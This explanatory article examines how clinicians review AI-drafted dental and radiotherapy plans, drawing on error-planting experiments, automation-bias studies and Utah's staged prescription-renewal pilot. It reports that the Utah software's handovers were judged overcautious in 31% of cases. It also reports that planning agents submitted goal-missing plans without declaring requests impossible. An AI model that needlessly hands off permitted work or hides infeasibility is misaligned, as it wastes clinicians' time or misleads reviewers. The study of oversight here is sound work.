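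The mark also helps to persuade patients, who may not be able to read an X-ray but can see a coloured box. RDH's *How artificial intelligence is changing periodontal assessment*, an article in the dental trade press, lists better "treatment acceptance" among the benefits of AI-enhanced images. Treatment acceptance is how readily patients agree to what the practice recommends, so it rises whether they agree to needed treatment for serious gum disease or to an unnecessary filling.

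A vendor's claim that practices find more treatment with its software has the same weakness. Suppose a practice places 30 more fillings a month after installing AI. The Amsterdam experts would have filled about 20 of the extra lesions if all of them had reached the outer dentine, but fewer than one if all were in the enamel. The practice's income rises by the same amount in both cases. Telling the two cases apart would require independent dentists to review the X-rays without knowing what the practice had done or whether it had used AI, and someone to follow the teeth for several years.

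Fees probably also affect which software sells. A program that halves false alarms, as dentalXrai Pro did in Pul's trial, spares patients unnecessary root canal treatments, but a practice that charges by the procedure would see this as lost income. It could more easily see the financial return from a program that marks every faint shadow. None of the trials here varied how dentists were paid, so the size of this effect is unknown. The participants also judged test images and earned no fee for choosing a filling, so the trials may underestimate how often AI leads to extra treatment in a practice.

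### Dentists who trusted the AI too little

*More than half of dental professionals using AI despite concerns* (2026) describes research by the Dental Defence Union in which over half of respondents used AI in clinical practice, but many worried about inaccurate results.

That caution is a disadvantage when the software is good. Removing deep decay can expose the pulp, the living tissue inside the tooth, so dentists would like to know the risk before they drill. *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform* describes an earlier experiment with a model that predicts such exposures. The model alone had an F1 score of 0.71, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The participants scored 0.59 without the model and 0.61 with it, so they would have done much better by following it every time. In response to this kind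 of distrust, *AI-initiated second opinions* proposes that the software keep its prediction hidden and request a second human opinion when it disagrees with the dentist.

### From marks to proposed treatment

*Artificial Intelligence in Contemporary Dentistry*, a 2026 review, notes that most research uses old images or validates the software, and that few studies have prospectively evaluated dental AI in everyday care. The trials of X-ray reading are therefore the closest evidence on how dentists would respond to a wrong treatment plan, but they don't test how dentists review a proposed treatment. After seeing a mark on an X-ray, a dentist still has to choose between monitoring, infiltration and a filling. In a treatment plan that choice is already made, so a dentist can check the X-ray, see that the decay is real, and approve a filling without considering whether the tooth needs one.

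## Do reviewers catch errors in finished plans?

Radiotherapy departments already use software that can draft a complete treatment plan, as dentists are starting to, and a member of staff has to check each plan before treatment. Researchers have put known mistakes into such plans and counted how many the reviewers caught. These experiments are the most direct test of plan review, although most used mock reviews, with no patient waiting for treatment.

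A radiotherapy plan starts with a CT scan on which a clinician or software outlines the target, such as the prostate, and the healthy organs around it. The prescription sets the dose, measured in gray (Gy), and the number of sessions. The planner then adds a margin of a few millimetres around the target, because the prostate moves as the bladder and rectum fill and the patient's position varies slightly between sessions. A margin that is too small can leave part of the prostate outside the beams, and one that is too large exposes the rectum to more radiation than necessary.

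Before treatment, a medical physicist reviews the plan. *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning* describes this review as an independent check of all the plan's technical details and of its quality against its clinical goals. It cites an estimate that external radiotherapy takes about 270 steps from consultation to treatment, around 100 of them in planning, so the physicist has a lot to check.

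### Twenty prostate plans, five with wrong entries

In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested physics review on plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, software their group in Houston is developing for clinics in poorer countries. A user enters the prescription, targets and margins in a form. The software then outlines the organs and produces the plan by itself.

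The researchers made plans from the scans of 20 past patients. Half of the patients had unusual anatomy, which gave the reviewers other problems to find. The correct dose to the prostate was 60 Gy, but the researchers entered 66 Gy for two patients. The correct margin around the prostate was 4 mm at the back, next to the rectum, and 6 mm elsewhere, but they entered 3 mm on all sides for four patients. One patient's plan had both errors, so five plans were faulty.

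Five physicists, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed the plans. They had the written standard with the correct doses and margins, but not the form with the user's entries, because Court and colleagues assume reviewers may not look at it. The researchers told them to assume a physician had already reviewed each plan, and didn't tell them which errors to look for. For the second ten plans, the researchers added "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" to the names of the target outlines to see if this helped.

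| | Plans 1–10, ordinary names | Plans 11–20, margin type in the names |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists who caught the wrong prescription | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Physicists who caught both wrong margins | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Physicists who caught neither wrong margin | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Correct margins left unflagged, for each of the three physicists who checked margins | 13%, 50%, 13% | 13%, 75%, 50% |

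The physicists caught most of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. The exact detection rate is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The abstract gives 80%, and the results section mentions two wrong prescriptions in the second phase, but the list of cases shows only one in each phase. If the list is right, they caught seven out of ten, or 70%.

The results for margins were much worse. Two physicists never commented on a margin, so they missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also flagged many correct margins. From the percentages, they seem to have flagged 31 of 48 correct margins, so only 12 of their 43 flags were right.

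One of the three physicists flagged 18 of the 20 plans. Picking 18 plans at random would catch all four wrong margins 63% of the time, so this physicist's perfect detection rate is little evidence of skill. The most selective of the three flagged ten plans. Ten random picks would include all four errors only about 4% of the time, so that physicist probably could tell wrong margins from correct ones, at least partly.

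Court and colleagues conclude that the added names didn't help. Two physicists raised fewer false alarms in the second phase, which could be due to the names, practice or chance. But even with the names, two physicists passed plans with "NonStandardMargin" in the outline's name, and the other three together flagged about half of the margins labelled as standard.

The false alarms probably happened because margins are hard to measure. Two physicists measured the margin by hand on the screen, and one rebuilt the enlarged outline in another planning system. A margin surrounds a three-dimensional shape, so a measurement on one slice can be misleading, and two planning systems can draw the same margin slightly differently. At the back of the prostate, the planted error was only 1 mm, not much more than the difference one might expect between two systems.

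In a third phase, the researchers added a reference outline 5 mm larger than the target on all sides to the first ten plans and asked the physicists to review them again. The outline didn't reduce the false alarms. One physicist who had ignored margins started flagging them, but only after learning that they were an issue.

The study participants' main proposal was to prevent the wrong entry. The software would fill in the hospital's usual margins and warn users who change them, and the group is now building both features. Participants ranked checklists, automatic checks, training and warnings in the user guide lower. Nobody has tested yet how well these measures would work here.

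The study had only five reviewers from one institution, but Court and colleagues argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change the conclusion, because the result was negative. Their argument is reasonable for the claim that a hospital can't rely on physics review to catch a wrong margin, but it doesn't make the percentages reliable. Five physicists at another hospital might all check margins, or none of them might. The study also left out the oncologists and therapists who review plans at other steps.

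### A sound plan built on a wrong entry

The plans with the wrong margins met their goals for covering the target. One goal was for at least 98% of the prostate target, including its margin, to receive 57 Gy or more. The median plan achieved 59.0 Gy on the target the software had used, but 56.2 Gy when the researchers measured the same plans on the target with the correct margin. For the pelvic lymph nodes, the figure fell from 44.9 to 41.8 Gy, against a goal of 44.65 Gy.

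The software had therefore made a good plan for the wrong target. Even a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong by comparing the dose with the goals, because both refer to the same incorrect outline. To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the outline with something outside the plan, such as the hospital's standard.

Clarity PSO (2021), a US patient-safety organisation, distinguishes clinical peer review from routine quality checks, which compare a plan with earlier documents or set expectations. A wrong dose is easy to find in a routine check because the physicist only has to compare the plan's 66 Gy with the 60 Gy in the earlier document. A wrong margin is harder to find because the physicist must first work out the number from a shape. The check would also miss the wrong dose if someone had written 66 Gy in the earlier document too, because the two numbers would match.

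Suppose a practice's implant-planning software lets the user set the minimum distance to the nerve. Someone changes it from 2 mm to 1 mm for an unusual case and forgets to change it back. For the next patient, the software proposes a long implant that ends 1.2 mm from the nerve canal. The summary lists the clearance as acceptable, the implant looks well placed under the crown, and the canal may be outlined accurately. A dentist who only checks whether the plan meets the software's limits will approve it, but one who measures the distance and remembers that it should be 2 mm will not.

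An old scan can cause the same problem. If the practice uploads a CBCT from before the tooth was extracted, the planner may place the implant in bone that has since shrunk. The plan would still match the scan. To catch the error, the dentist would have to check the scan's date or notice that the ridge in the patient's mouth is narrower than the one on the screen.

### An approval that nobody treated as a check

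An earlier experiment with the same software tested the approval steps that come before the plan is finished. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, told participants that the experiment was testing how easy the system was to use, and didn't mention that some cases contained errors.

Four trainee radiation oncologists compared ten request forms with the patients' prescriptions and together caught 75% of the planted errors. Two of them missed a wrong choice of lymph nodes, which the form showed in a dense list. After the researchers reorganised the list by left and right side, five new trainees caught every error. The test was small and each layout was tested on different trainees, but the new layout may well have helped.

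Five radiation therapists checked CT scans, and four of them caught all three errors. The fifth also noticed all three and said so aloud, but was distracted and approved every scan anyway, and so was credited with catching only a third of the errors. A dentist could similarly notice a problem with an implant plan, take a phone call and then approve it.

Physicists did worst when approving the outlines just before the software made the plan. They had to upload a file, match the name of each organ and look through a long PDF of the outlines. The first physicist caught one of two errors. The researchers then fixed a bug that had hidden a warning about edited outlines, and started again with fewer cases and a single error, an outline with several slices missing. All of the remaining physicists missed this error.

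The 0% detection rate is based on one error and three physicists. If each had a 50% chance of catching it, all three would miss it about one time in eight. The physicists' explanations are more informative than the rate. They saw the step as a task needed for the case to proceed, some said that outlining wasn't part of their clinical job, and they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the physicians. Even so, they rated their confidence in using the system at 4 out of 5.

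A dental practice could create the same kind of step by asking an assistant to confirm the nerve outline before the dentist sees the plan. The software would record the confirmation, and the dentist might reasonably assume that someone had compared the outline with the scan.

Physicists do better when plan review is their usual job. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight physicists ten automated plans each, five of them faulty. Reviewing as usual, the physicists between them caught 27 of the 40 errors (68%). They caught 88% in a second set of plans, which they reviewed with a checklist. Eight trainees without the checklist caught 53%. Only a quarter of the physicists noticed without the checklist that the overall dose was set too high or too low.

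Automation bias may not explain why the physicists missed a third of the errors. The paper cites two earlier studies of physics review, not specifically of automated plans, in which physicists caught 67% and 63% of errors. The errors were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but physicists may miss about a third of errors regardless of who or what drafted the plan. Researchers could test this by varying only what physicists are told about who or what drafted the plans. In the study with the 63% rate, several kinds of check together caught 97% of errors before they affected the patient.

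### Did the oncologists trust the outlines, or just agree on them?

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) suggest that automation bias affected two experienced oncologists in Iran. The oncologists first outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they edited outlines that a commercial AI program had drawn on the same scans. Three experts then agreed on a reference outline for each scan, and the researchers used the Dice score to measure how closely the oncologists' outlines overlapped with it.

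The software's prostate outlines scored 74% on average. Editing raised the score to 81% for one oncologist and 80% for the other, but the outlines they had drawn by hand scored 85% and 83%. Editing therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the software's outlines and the oncologists' own.

The overlap between the two oncologists' outlines rose from 78% to 89% with the software's help. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, as it was when the surgeons all left the same knee settings alone. The oncologists' lower scores against the reference are better evidence that the draft influenced them, since both had shown they could draw a more accurate outline.

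The design still can't show that the oncologists failed to notice the errors. The researchers didn't plant any errors, time the editing, or ask the oncologists what they had seen. As Arjmandi and colleagues acknowledge, the oncologists may have noticed the remaining differences and decided the outlines were good enough. A loss of 3 or 4 percentage points is also small compared with their usual variation, since one oncologist's two hand-drawn versions of the same prostates overlapped by only 86%. Both oncologists always drew by hand first, so a change in how carefully they worked could also explain part of the difference.

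The study is therefore good evidence that starting from a draft moves the final outline closer to it, as the AI's estimates influenced the pathologists, but weak evidence of automation bias. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting a clear error in some outlines and asking the oncologists to mark anything they noticed but did not change.

The researchers also made new radiation plans from each set of outlines, and all met the hospital's dose criteria. This is weak evidence that the outlines were accurate, because the plans in Houston also met their coverage goals for targets with the wrong margin. When the researchers kept the original beams and changed only the outlines, the oncologists' edited outlines of the prostate sometimes appeared better covered than the more accurate hand-drawn ones. The edited outlines were too small in the middle, so a larger share of the outlined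 area fell inside the beams.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues gave primary-care doctors a similar test using AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

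On average, the doctors left about two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

A message is much simpler than an implant plan, but reviewing a drafted message is closer to plan approval than reading an X-ray is, because the doctor receives finished work and has to decide whether to send it. Doctors also make mistakes when they write 18 replies from scratch, and the simulation had no group that did this, so it doesn't show whether patients would have received fewer errors without the AI.

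### Do reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare?

As in most of the experiments with AI advice, reviewers in these simulations encountered errors far more often than they should in practice. A quarter of the prostate plans, half of the plans in the checklist study and 22% of the message drafts contained errors. Johnson and colleagues point out in *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review* that in everyday work a physicist may check several plans before finding a significant problem.

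In psychology experiments, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a particular object tend to miss a larger share of the objects when few of the pictures contain one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. The volunteers seem to give up sooner on each picture and become readier to say the object is absent. The effect might be smaller or larger in plan review, which also involves reading, measuring and comparing numbers.

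None of the plan-review experiments described here varied the share of faulty plans, so they can't show how much the rarity of faulty plans affects whether reviewers catch them. The practical obstacle to testing this is reviewers' time. If 1 plan in 50 is faulty, each reviewer has to check 250 plans to see five faulty ones. Most participants in the checklist study took less than 30 minutes per plan, but even at 15 minutes each, 250 plans would take more than 60 hours.

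Hiding faulty plans in ordinary work makes a test more realistic, because reviewers aren't expecting it. In radiation oncology, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) placed plans with simulated errors among those that doctors were reviewing at their regular peer-review meetings (*A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*). Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, report that 45% of simulated errors went undetected at such meetings. The same reviewers weren't also tested in a setting where errors were common, so the rarity of errors may not explain all of the misses. Some could be due to the short time a meeting can spend on each plan, or to errors that are hard to see at any frequency.

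Reviewers' expectations do seem to affect what they catch. The physicist in Houston who ignored margins for 20 plans began to flag them after learning that they might be wrong, without a new measuring tool or more experience. That is one person, though, and a reviewer who expects errors may flag correct plans too.

Careful checking is also less rewarding when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 plans have a wrong margin, and that reviewers perform like the three physicists who checked margins, catching every error but flagging 65% of the correct plans. They would catch all 20 errors and raise about 640 false alarms, so only about 3% of their flags would be right. Few departments would keep up such a check for long. Reviewers would probably learn to ignore small discrepancies and would then miss some real errors.

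A dentist who places 50 implants a year would have the same problem. If the planner makes a serious error in outlining the nerve canal in 1 case out of 200, the dentist will see this error about once every four years. The planner may also often choose a slightly longer implant than the dentist likes, so the dentist corrects the length almost every week. After a year or two, the dentist can check the length quickly and accurately but has never seen a bad canal outline. When one appears, the dentist may shorten the implant by one size, feel that they have reviewed the plan properly, and approve it without scrolling through the slices.

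## When should a clinician review a plan, and how closely?

A dentist who changes a proposed plan may correct an error or introduce one. The physicists in Houston flagged about 31 correct margins, and in a working clinic someone might have changed some of them and introduced errors. Whether review makes plans safer depends on how many faulty plans the software produces, how many of them the reviewer catches and how many sound plans the reviewer makes worse.

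### Errors that review removes and adds

Let p be the share of plans that are faulty, d the share of faulty plans that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of sound plans that the reviewer spoils. The share of plans with an error after review is then:

errors left = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The table works this out for two invented sets of 1,000 plans.

| | p = 5%, d = 60%, f = 1% | p = 1%, d = 40%, f = 1% |
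|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans before review | 50 | 10 |
| Faulty plans the reviewer misses | 20 | 6 |
| Sound plans the reviewer spoils | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Plans with an error after review | 29.5 | 15.9 |

Review removes about 20 errors from the first set and adds about six to the second. The second set has a lower d because reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But even with d at 60%, review would raise the number of plans with an error in that set from 10 to 13.9.

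Review lowers the number of errors only if p, the share of plans that are faulty, is greater than f / (d + f), where d is the share of faulty plans the reviewer catches and f is the share of sound plans the reviewer spoils. With f at 1%, this threshold is about 1.6% when d is 60% and 2.4% when d is 40%. For a more careful reviewer who spoils only 1 sound plan in 500 and catches 40% of the faulty ones, the threshold is 0.5%.

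No dental study seems to have measured f. The share of sound plans that dentists change is not a good estimate of it, because most changes probably leave the plan about as good as it was. Orthodontists changed 87% of Invisalign's first plans, and nobody knows how many of those plans became worse. Review helps in both examples if f is 0.1% and does harm in both if f is 5%.

Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. Let L be the harm avoided by catching one faulty plan, M the harm done by spoiling one sound plan, and c the cost of reviewing a plan, all in the same units. Review pays when:

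p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·M + c

In the second example, the left side is 0.004L and the right side is 0.0099M + c. If the two harms are equal, review isn't worth doing even when c is zero. L would have to be more than about 2.5 times M. Suppose that a typical missed fault sends the drill into the nerve canal, while a typical spoiled plan gives the patient an implant one size shorter than ideal. If L is 20 times M, the left side is 0.08M, and review is worth doing as long as c is less than about 0.07M per plan. Patients as a group are then better off, even though review raises the number of plans with an error from 10 to 15.9.

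Knowing whether review raises or lowers the number of errors is therefore not enough to decide whether to continue it. Review can reduce the number of errors and still do more harm than good if the reviewer fixes many trivial faults but introduces a few serious ones. A dentist who tilts an implant towards the nerve because they dislike the planner's angle does more harm than several cosmetic corrections can make up for. One way to keep f low is to change a plan only for a reason the dentist can state, not for taste.

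### Do doctors make good AI advice worse?

In the second example, the reviewer makes good software worse. There is some evidence that people do this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

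On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Combining them improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The formula for errors would predict this pattern, since better software leaves reviewers fewer faults to correct and more good plans that they could make worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average assisted person scored at about the 70th percentile of unassisted people. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

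These averages are a weak guide to implant planning. The experiments covered very different tasks, and about 93% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Comparing against "the better of the two" is also a strict test, because a practice would have to know in advance whether the dentist or the software was better at a given case.

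In the update, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. This analysis was exploratory, so the division of labour may not have caused the better results, but the finding may still be useful. For an implant, the software could measure the distances while the dentist judged whether the nerve outline was right and whether the patient wanted an implant.

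The closest medical test is *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial of treatment decisions. It randomised 92 doctors to answer questions about up to five written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

This trial gives little evidence that doctors using GPT-4 did worse than GPT-4 alone. After adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored only 0.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 7.2 points lower to 9 points higher. The interval is wide partly because GPT-4 alone supplied only 25 answers, five for each case. The scoring also did not deduct points for bad suggestions, so an answer that combined a sound plan with a dangerous one could still score well. In the same team's diagnostic trial, however, GPT-4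 alone scored much higher than the doctors who used it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* treats both trials as only indirect evidence for surgery, since the doctors were not making decisions during actual surgical care.

Later work points the other way, at least for written strategies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. They scored each strategy from 0 to 100 by how many of an expert panel's requirements it met. Physicians scored 53.4 without help and 66.3 with an AI system. The system's own answers to the same cases, in the same format, scored 19 points higher than those of physicians using it, even though the system's were shorter.

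On this measure, the physicians left out a lot of good content. But a physician who read about an alternative treatment and left it out as irrelevant would lose points, and the score doesn't show whether any patient would have been worse off. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a medical technology company. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues likewise found that doctors with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone.

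None of this work measured d and f separately. A doctor who ignores a good suggestion loses the same points as one who makes a good plan worse. The results are a reason to avoid unnecessary changes, but they don't justify letting software place implants without review, especially since the planner that Das and colleagues tested agreed with experts less closely than the experts agreed with each other.

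### Three points for a review

A clinician can review a case before the software plans it, before anything is made from the plan, and before any irreversible step.

For the missing molar, the first review covers the inputs: the patient's name, the date of the scan, the tooth number, the alignment of the two scans, the outline of the nerve and the distance limits set in the software. An error here carries through to the plan, as the wrong margins did in Houston. It is also easiest to correct at this point, because the software can produce a new plan in minutes. The dentist may simply click through the review to get to the plan, as the physicists did with the organ outlines. This is less likely if the review includes a specific task, such as following the nerve canal through the slices.

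In the second review, the clinician compares the finished plan with the images, the records and the patient's wishes. After this review, the lab prints the surgical guide or the company makes the aligners, so changes cost money and take time.

The third review happens just before the dentist drills, files enamel or removes a tooth. Its purpose is to catch anything that has changed since the approval. For example, the patient may have started a blood thinner or had second thoughts, or the guide may not seat properly. Aligner treatment can require this review several times, because the dentist may file enamel before more than one tray. Filing is permanent, even if the patient later stops wearing the trays.

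Three reviews are much better than one only if they use different evidence. Suppose each catches half of the serious faults that reach it. If the reviews are independent, 12.5% of the faults get through all three. But if the dentist looks at the same coloured nerve outline each time, they will probably miss the same faults, and close to 50% could get through. The CBCT slices, the planned crown and the patient's mouth can each reveal a different kind of mistake.

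### What should trigger a full review?

A practice that fully reviews every plan may lose the time the software saved, so it needs a way to choose which plans to review most closely. There seems to be no published list of triggers for closer review of AI-drafted implant or aligner plans. The six in the table are suggestions based on how plans can go wrong.

| Trigger | Example | Who or what could notice it |
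|---|---|---|
| The next step is irreversible | The aligner plan calls for removing two premolars | A fixed rule, from the type of treatment |
| The implant is close to a nerve | The plan shows 2.3 mm of clearance | A fixed rule, if the nerve outline is right |
| Data are missing | The only CBCT predates the extraction | A fixed rule for dates and files, a person for questions nobody asked |
| The anatomy is unusual | The nerve canal splits in two | The dentist, or software trained to recognise it |
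| Two planners disagree | Two programs place the implant tip 3 mm apart | A fixed rule that compares the plans |
| The plan may not fit the patient's wishes | The patient wants to avoid surgery | The dentist, by asking |

Triggers can help even when reviewing every plan would do harm. If triggers pick out 200 of the 1,000 plans in the earlier example, including seven of the 10 faulty ones, the same reviewer (d = 40%, f = 1%) misses 4.2 of those seven faults and makes about 1.9 sound plans faulty. The other three faults go through unreviewed. That leaves about 9.1 errors, compared with 10 with no review and 15.9 when every plan is reviewed. If the dentist uses the time saved to review more closely and catches 60% of the faults in the selected plans, the total falls to 7.7.

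A trigger set at 2 mm will almost never fire if the planner already keeps every implant at least 2 mm from the nerve. If the nerve outline can be off by 1 mm, a dentist who wants a true clearance of 2 mm should fully review any plan that shows less than 3 mm. A practice should also limit the number of triggers, because six that each fire independently in 10% of cases would send 47% of all plans to full review.

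If disagreement between plans triggers clinician review, the plans need to come from two different planners, not one planner run twice. Even two programs may share a weakness if their developers trained them on similar scans, so their agreement doesn't prove that the plan is sound.

Prescription renewals offer a good example of written triggers. Utah is testing software from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed rules for the riskier drugs. Before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the software would ask about unusual bruising and bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers that interact with the drug, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" answer would send the request to a physician.

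The memo adds triggers that don't depend on the patient's answers. Patients on these three drugs would have to see a physician at about day 90, and the software couldn't release a renewal without current lab results on file. It could never renew a short course of steroids by itself, and the memo would take flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, off the list. A dental practice could write its rules in the same way, with questions for the patient, data that must be on file, and treatments the software may not plan at all.

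### Do planning agents recognise an impossible request?

A planning agent that stops and asks for help at the right time would reduce the need for outside triggers. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) tested whether radiotherapy planning systems do this, using data from 30 past patients with head and neck cancer. The systems received requests with known correct decisions and could either submit a plan or hand the case over for review.

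The four kinds of task that counted towards the main score included requests with a dose goal for a nerve that was missing from the case, and requests with an obvious contradiction, such as requiring at least 78 Gy in nearly all of the target while limiting the dose anywhere in the body to 77 Gy. They also included hard but possible requests, for which the system was supposed to submit a plan.

The last kind hid its contradiction in the anatomy. The target overlapped the jawbone, and the request demanded a high dose to one and a low dose to the other. Let O be the number of voxels (small cubes of the scan) that lie in both, m the number of target voxels that the goals allow to receive too little, and n the number of jawbone voxels that they allow to receive too much. No plan can meet both goals if:

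O > m + n

For example, if 100 voxels overlap and the goals allow 40 underdosed and 30 overdosed voxels, at least 30 voxels must violate one of the goals. The systems had all the numbers needed for this calculation but had to do it themselves.

Nusrat and Thind tested two systems built on Terra, a large OpenAI model. In the first, the model read the request once and either handed it over or passed it to an ordinary planning script. In the second, a full agent, the model carried out every planning step. The first system made the right decision 95.4% of the time and the second 92.1%. But on the overlap contradictions, the first handed over only 10 of 20 attempts and the second only 5 of 20. Simple arithmetic checks written to catch these contradictions caught nine of the ten cases.

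The high totals are possible because the overlap cases made up only about 9% of the score, so an agent that missed all of them could still score about 91%. The score also didn't measure the quality of the submitted plans. On the hard but possible requests, every system based on Terra or the script always submitted a plan, but 24% of these plans missed a required goal that an existing plan had met.

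In all 15 of its misses, the full agent used up its three optimisations and submitted a plan that listed the unmet goals, without calling the request impossible. A reviewer would have seen that something was wrong, but might have sent the plan back for another attempt that couldn't succeed. The agent's instructions may have contributed, because they required it to demonstrate the conflict before handing over an impossible request.

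The test was small and included no barely feasible overlap requests, so it can't show whether an agent that caught more contradictions would also hand over too many feasible cases. The arithmetic checks also had an advantage because Nusrat and Thind wrote them for these particular conflicts, and such checks catch only the problems someone has thought of.

Similar arithmetic applies to implant planning. Suppose a patient has 11 mm of bone above the nerve canal, and the practice's settings require an implant at least 10 mm long and 2 mm of clearance. Together, these rules require 12 mm of bone, so no plan can meet both. An automatic check can find this before the planner starts. The planner should then hand the case to the dentist rather than return the least bad plan with a 10 mm implant. The dentist can consider a shorter implant, a bone graft or a bridge.

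### An agent with no way to stop

Nusrat and Thind also read the logs of SAGE, an agent that plans radiosurgery, which treats small brain tumours with a high dose of focused radiation. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAGE works. A language model adjusts the priorities of the dose goals, planning software calculates the dose, and the model uses the result to adjust the priorities again. This repeats until the plan meets every goal or the model has made ten attempts. A person then accepts the plan or sends it back for refinement.

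The logs cover 39 runs for 31 patients between July and September 2026. SAGE met every goal in 35 runs, usually at the first calculation. The other four runs, two for each of two patients, used all ten attempts and still missed one goal. In one of these runs, the volume of healthy brain receiving at least 12 Gy stayed between 11.6 and 12.3 cm³, above the limit of 10 cm³.

SAGE correctly named the failing goals in all 88 of its replies. But its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for review, so it could only try again. For one patient's second run, the instructions required it to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum dose still failed after four attempts. The maximum dose failed ten times, but SAGE never wrote the phrase. The model could see only the three most recent attempts and never the attempt number, so at the seventh attempt it counted three and postponed the warning.

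Nusrat and Thind conclude that an agent needs a stop action, a rule for when to use it, and the information the rule depends on. SAGE had no stop action, and its one warning rule depended on a count it couldn't access. The logs can't show whether a better planner would have met the goals in those four runs, and they cover only one agent at one hospital.

A person decides at the end of a SAGE run, so the missing stop doesn't necessarily put a patient at risk, but it does make the handover less useful. A physicist who gets a plan with one unmet goal has to work out whether to ask for another run or change the goal, and for both of these patients the second run also failed. A good handover from an implant planner would list the limit it couldn't meet, what it had tried and the remaining options, so that the dentist doesn't have to work these out from the final picture.

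### Utah's staged approach to autonomy

Under staged autonomy, clinicians check everything at first and can check less as the software builds a track record. Utah's pilot for prescription renewals uses this approach, although a renewal is a much smaller decision than a treatment plan.

Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company followed a contract. The software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a treatment, and the list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine lab tests.

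Published accounts disagree about the stages of physician review in Doctronic's Utah pilot, which uses AI to renew prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, then review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the fact. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that the first stage covers 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second stage will cover only 10% of cases.

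If 250 patients were spread evenly over 190 drugs, the state would have seen little more than one patient per drug before reducing the checks. In the second stage, if 1 renewal in 200 is wrong, a review of 1,000 renewals would include about five wrong ones, but a 10% sample of those renewals would have a 61% chance of including none.

The pilot was still in its first stage after about seven months, so a physician was approving every renewal. In April, the state's medical licensing board had called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce cited those physician reviews in its reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

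Fierce Healthcare also gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The software sent the other 28% of requests to a physician, who judged 31% of these handovers overcautious. Those handovers made up about 9% of all requests, a fairly small share for a cautious system.

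The 97% figure is generous because one favourable opinion out of two was enough. The 91% is only an acceptance rate, so it doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged information that the software had collected. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be a stronger test, but none of the published results mention this.

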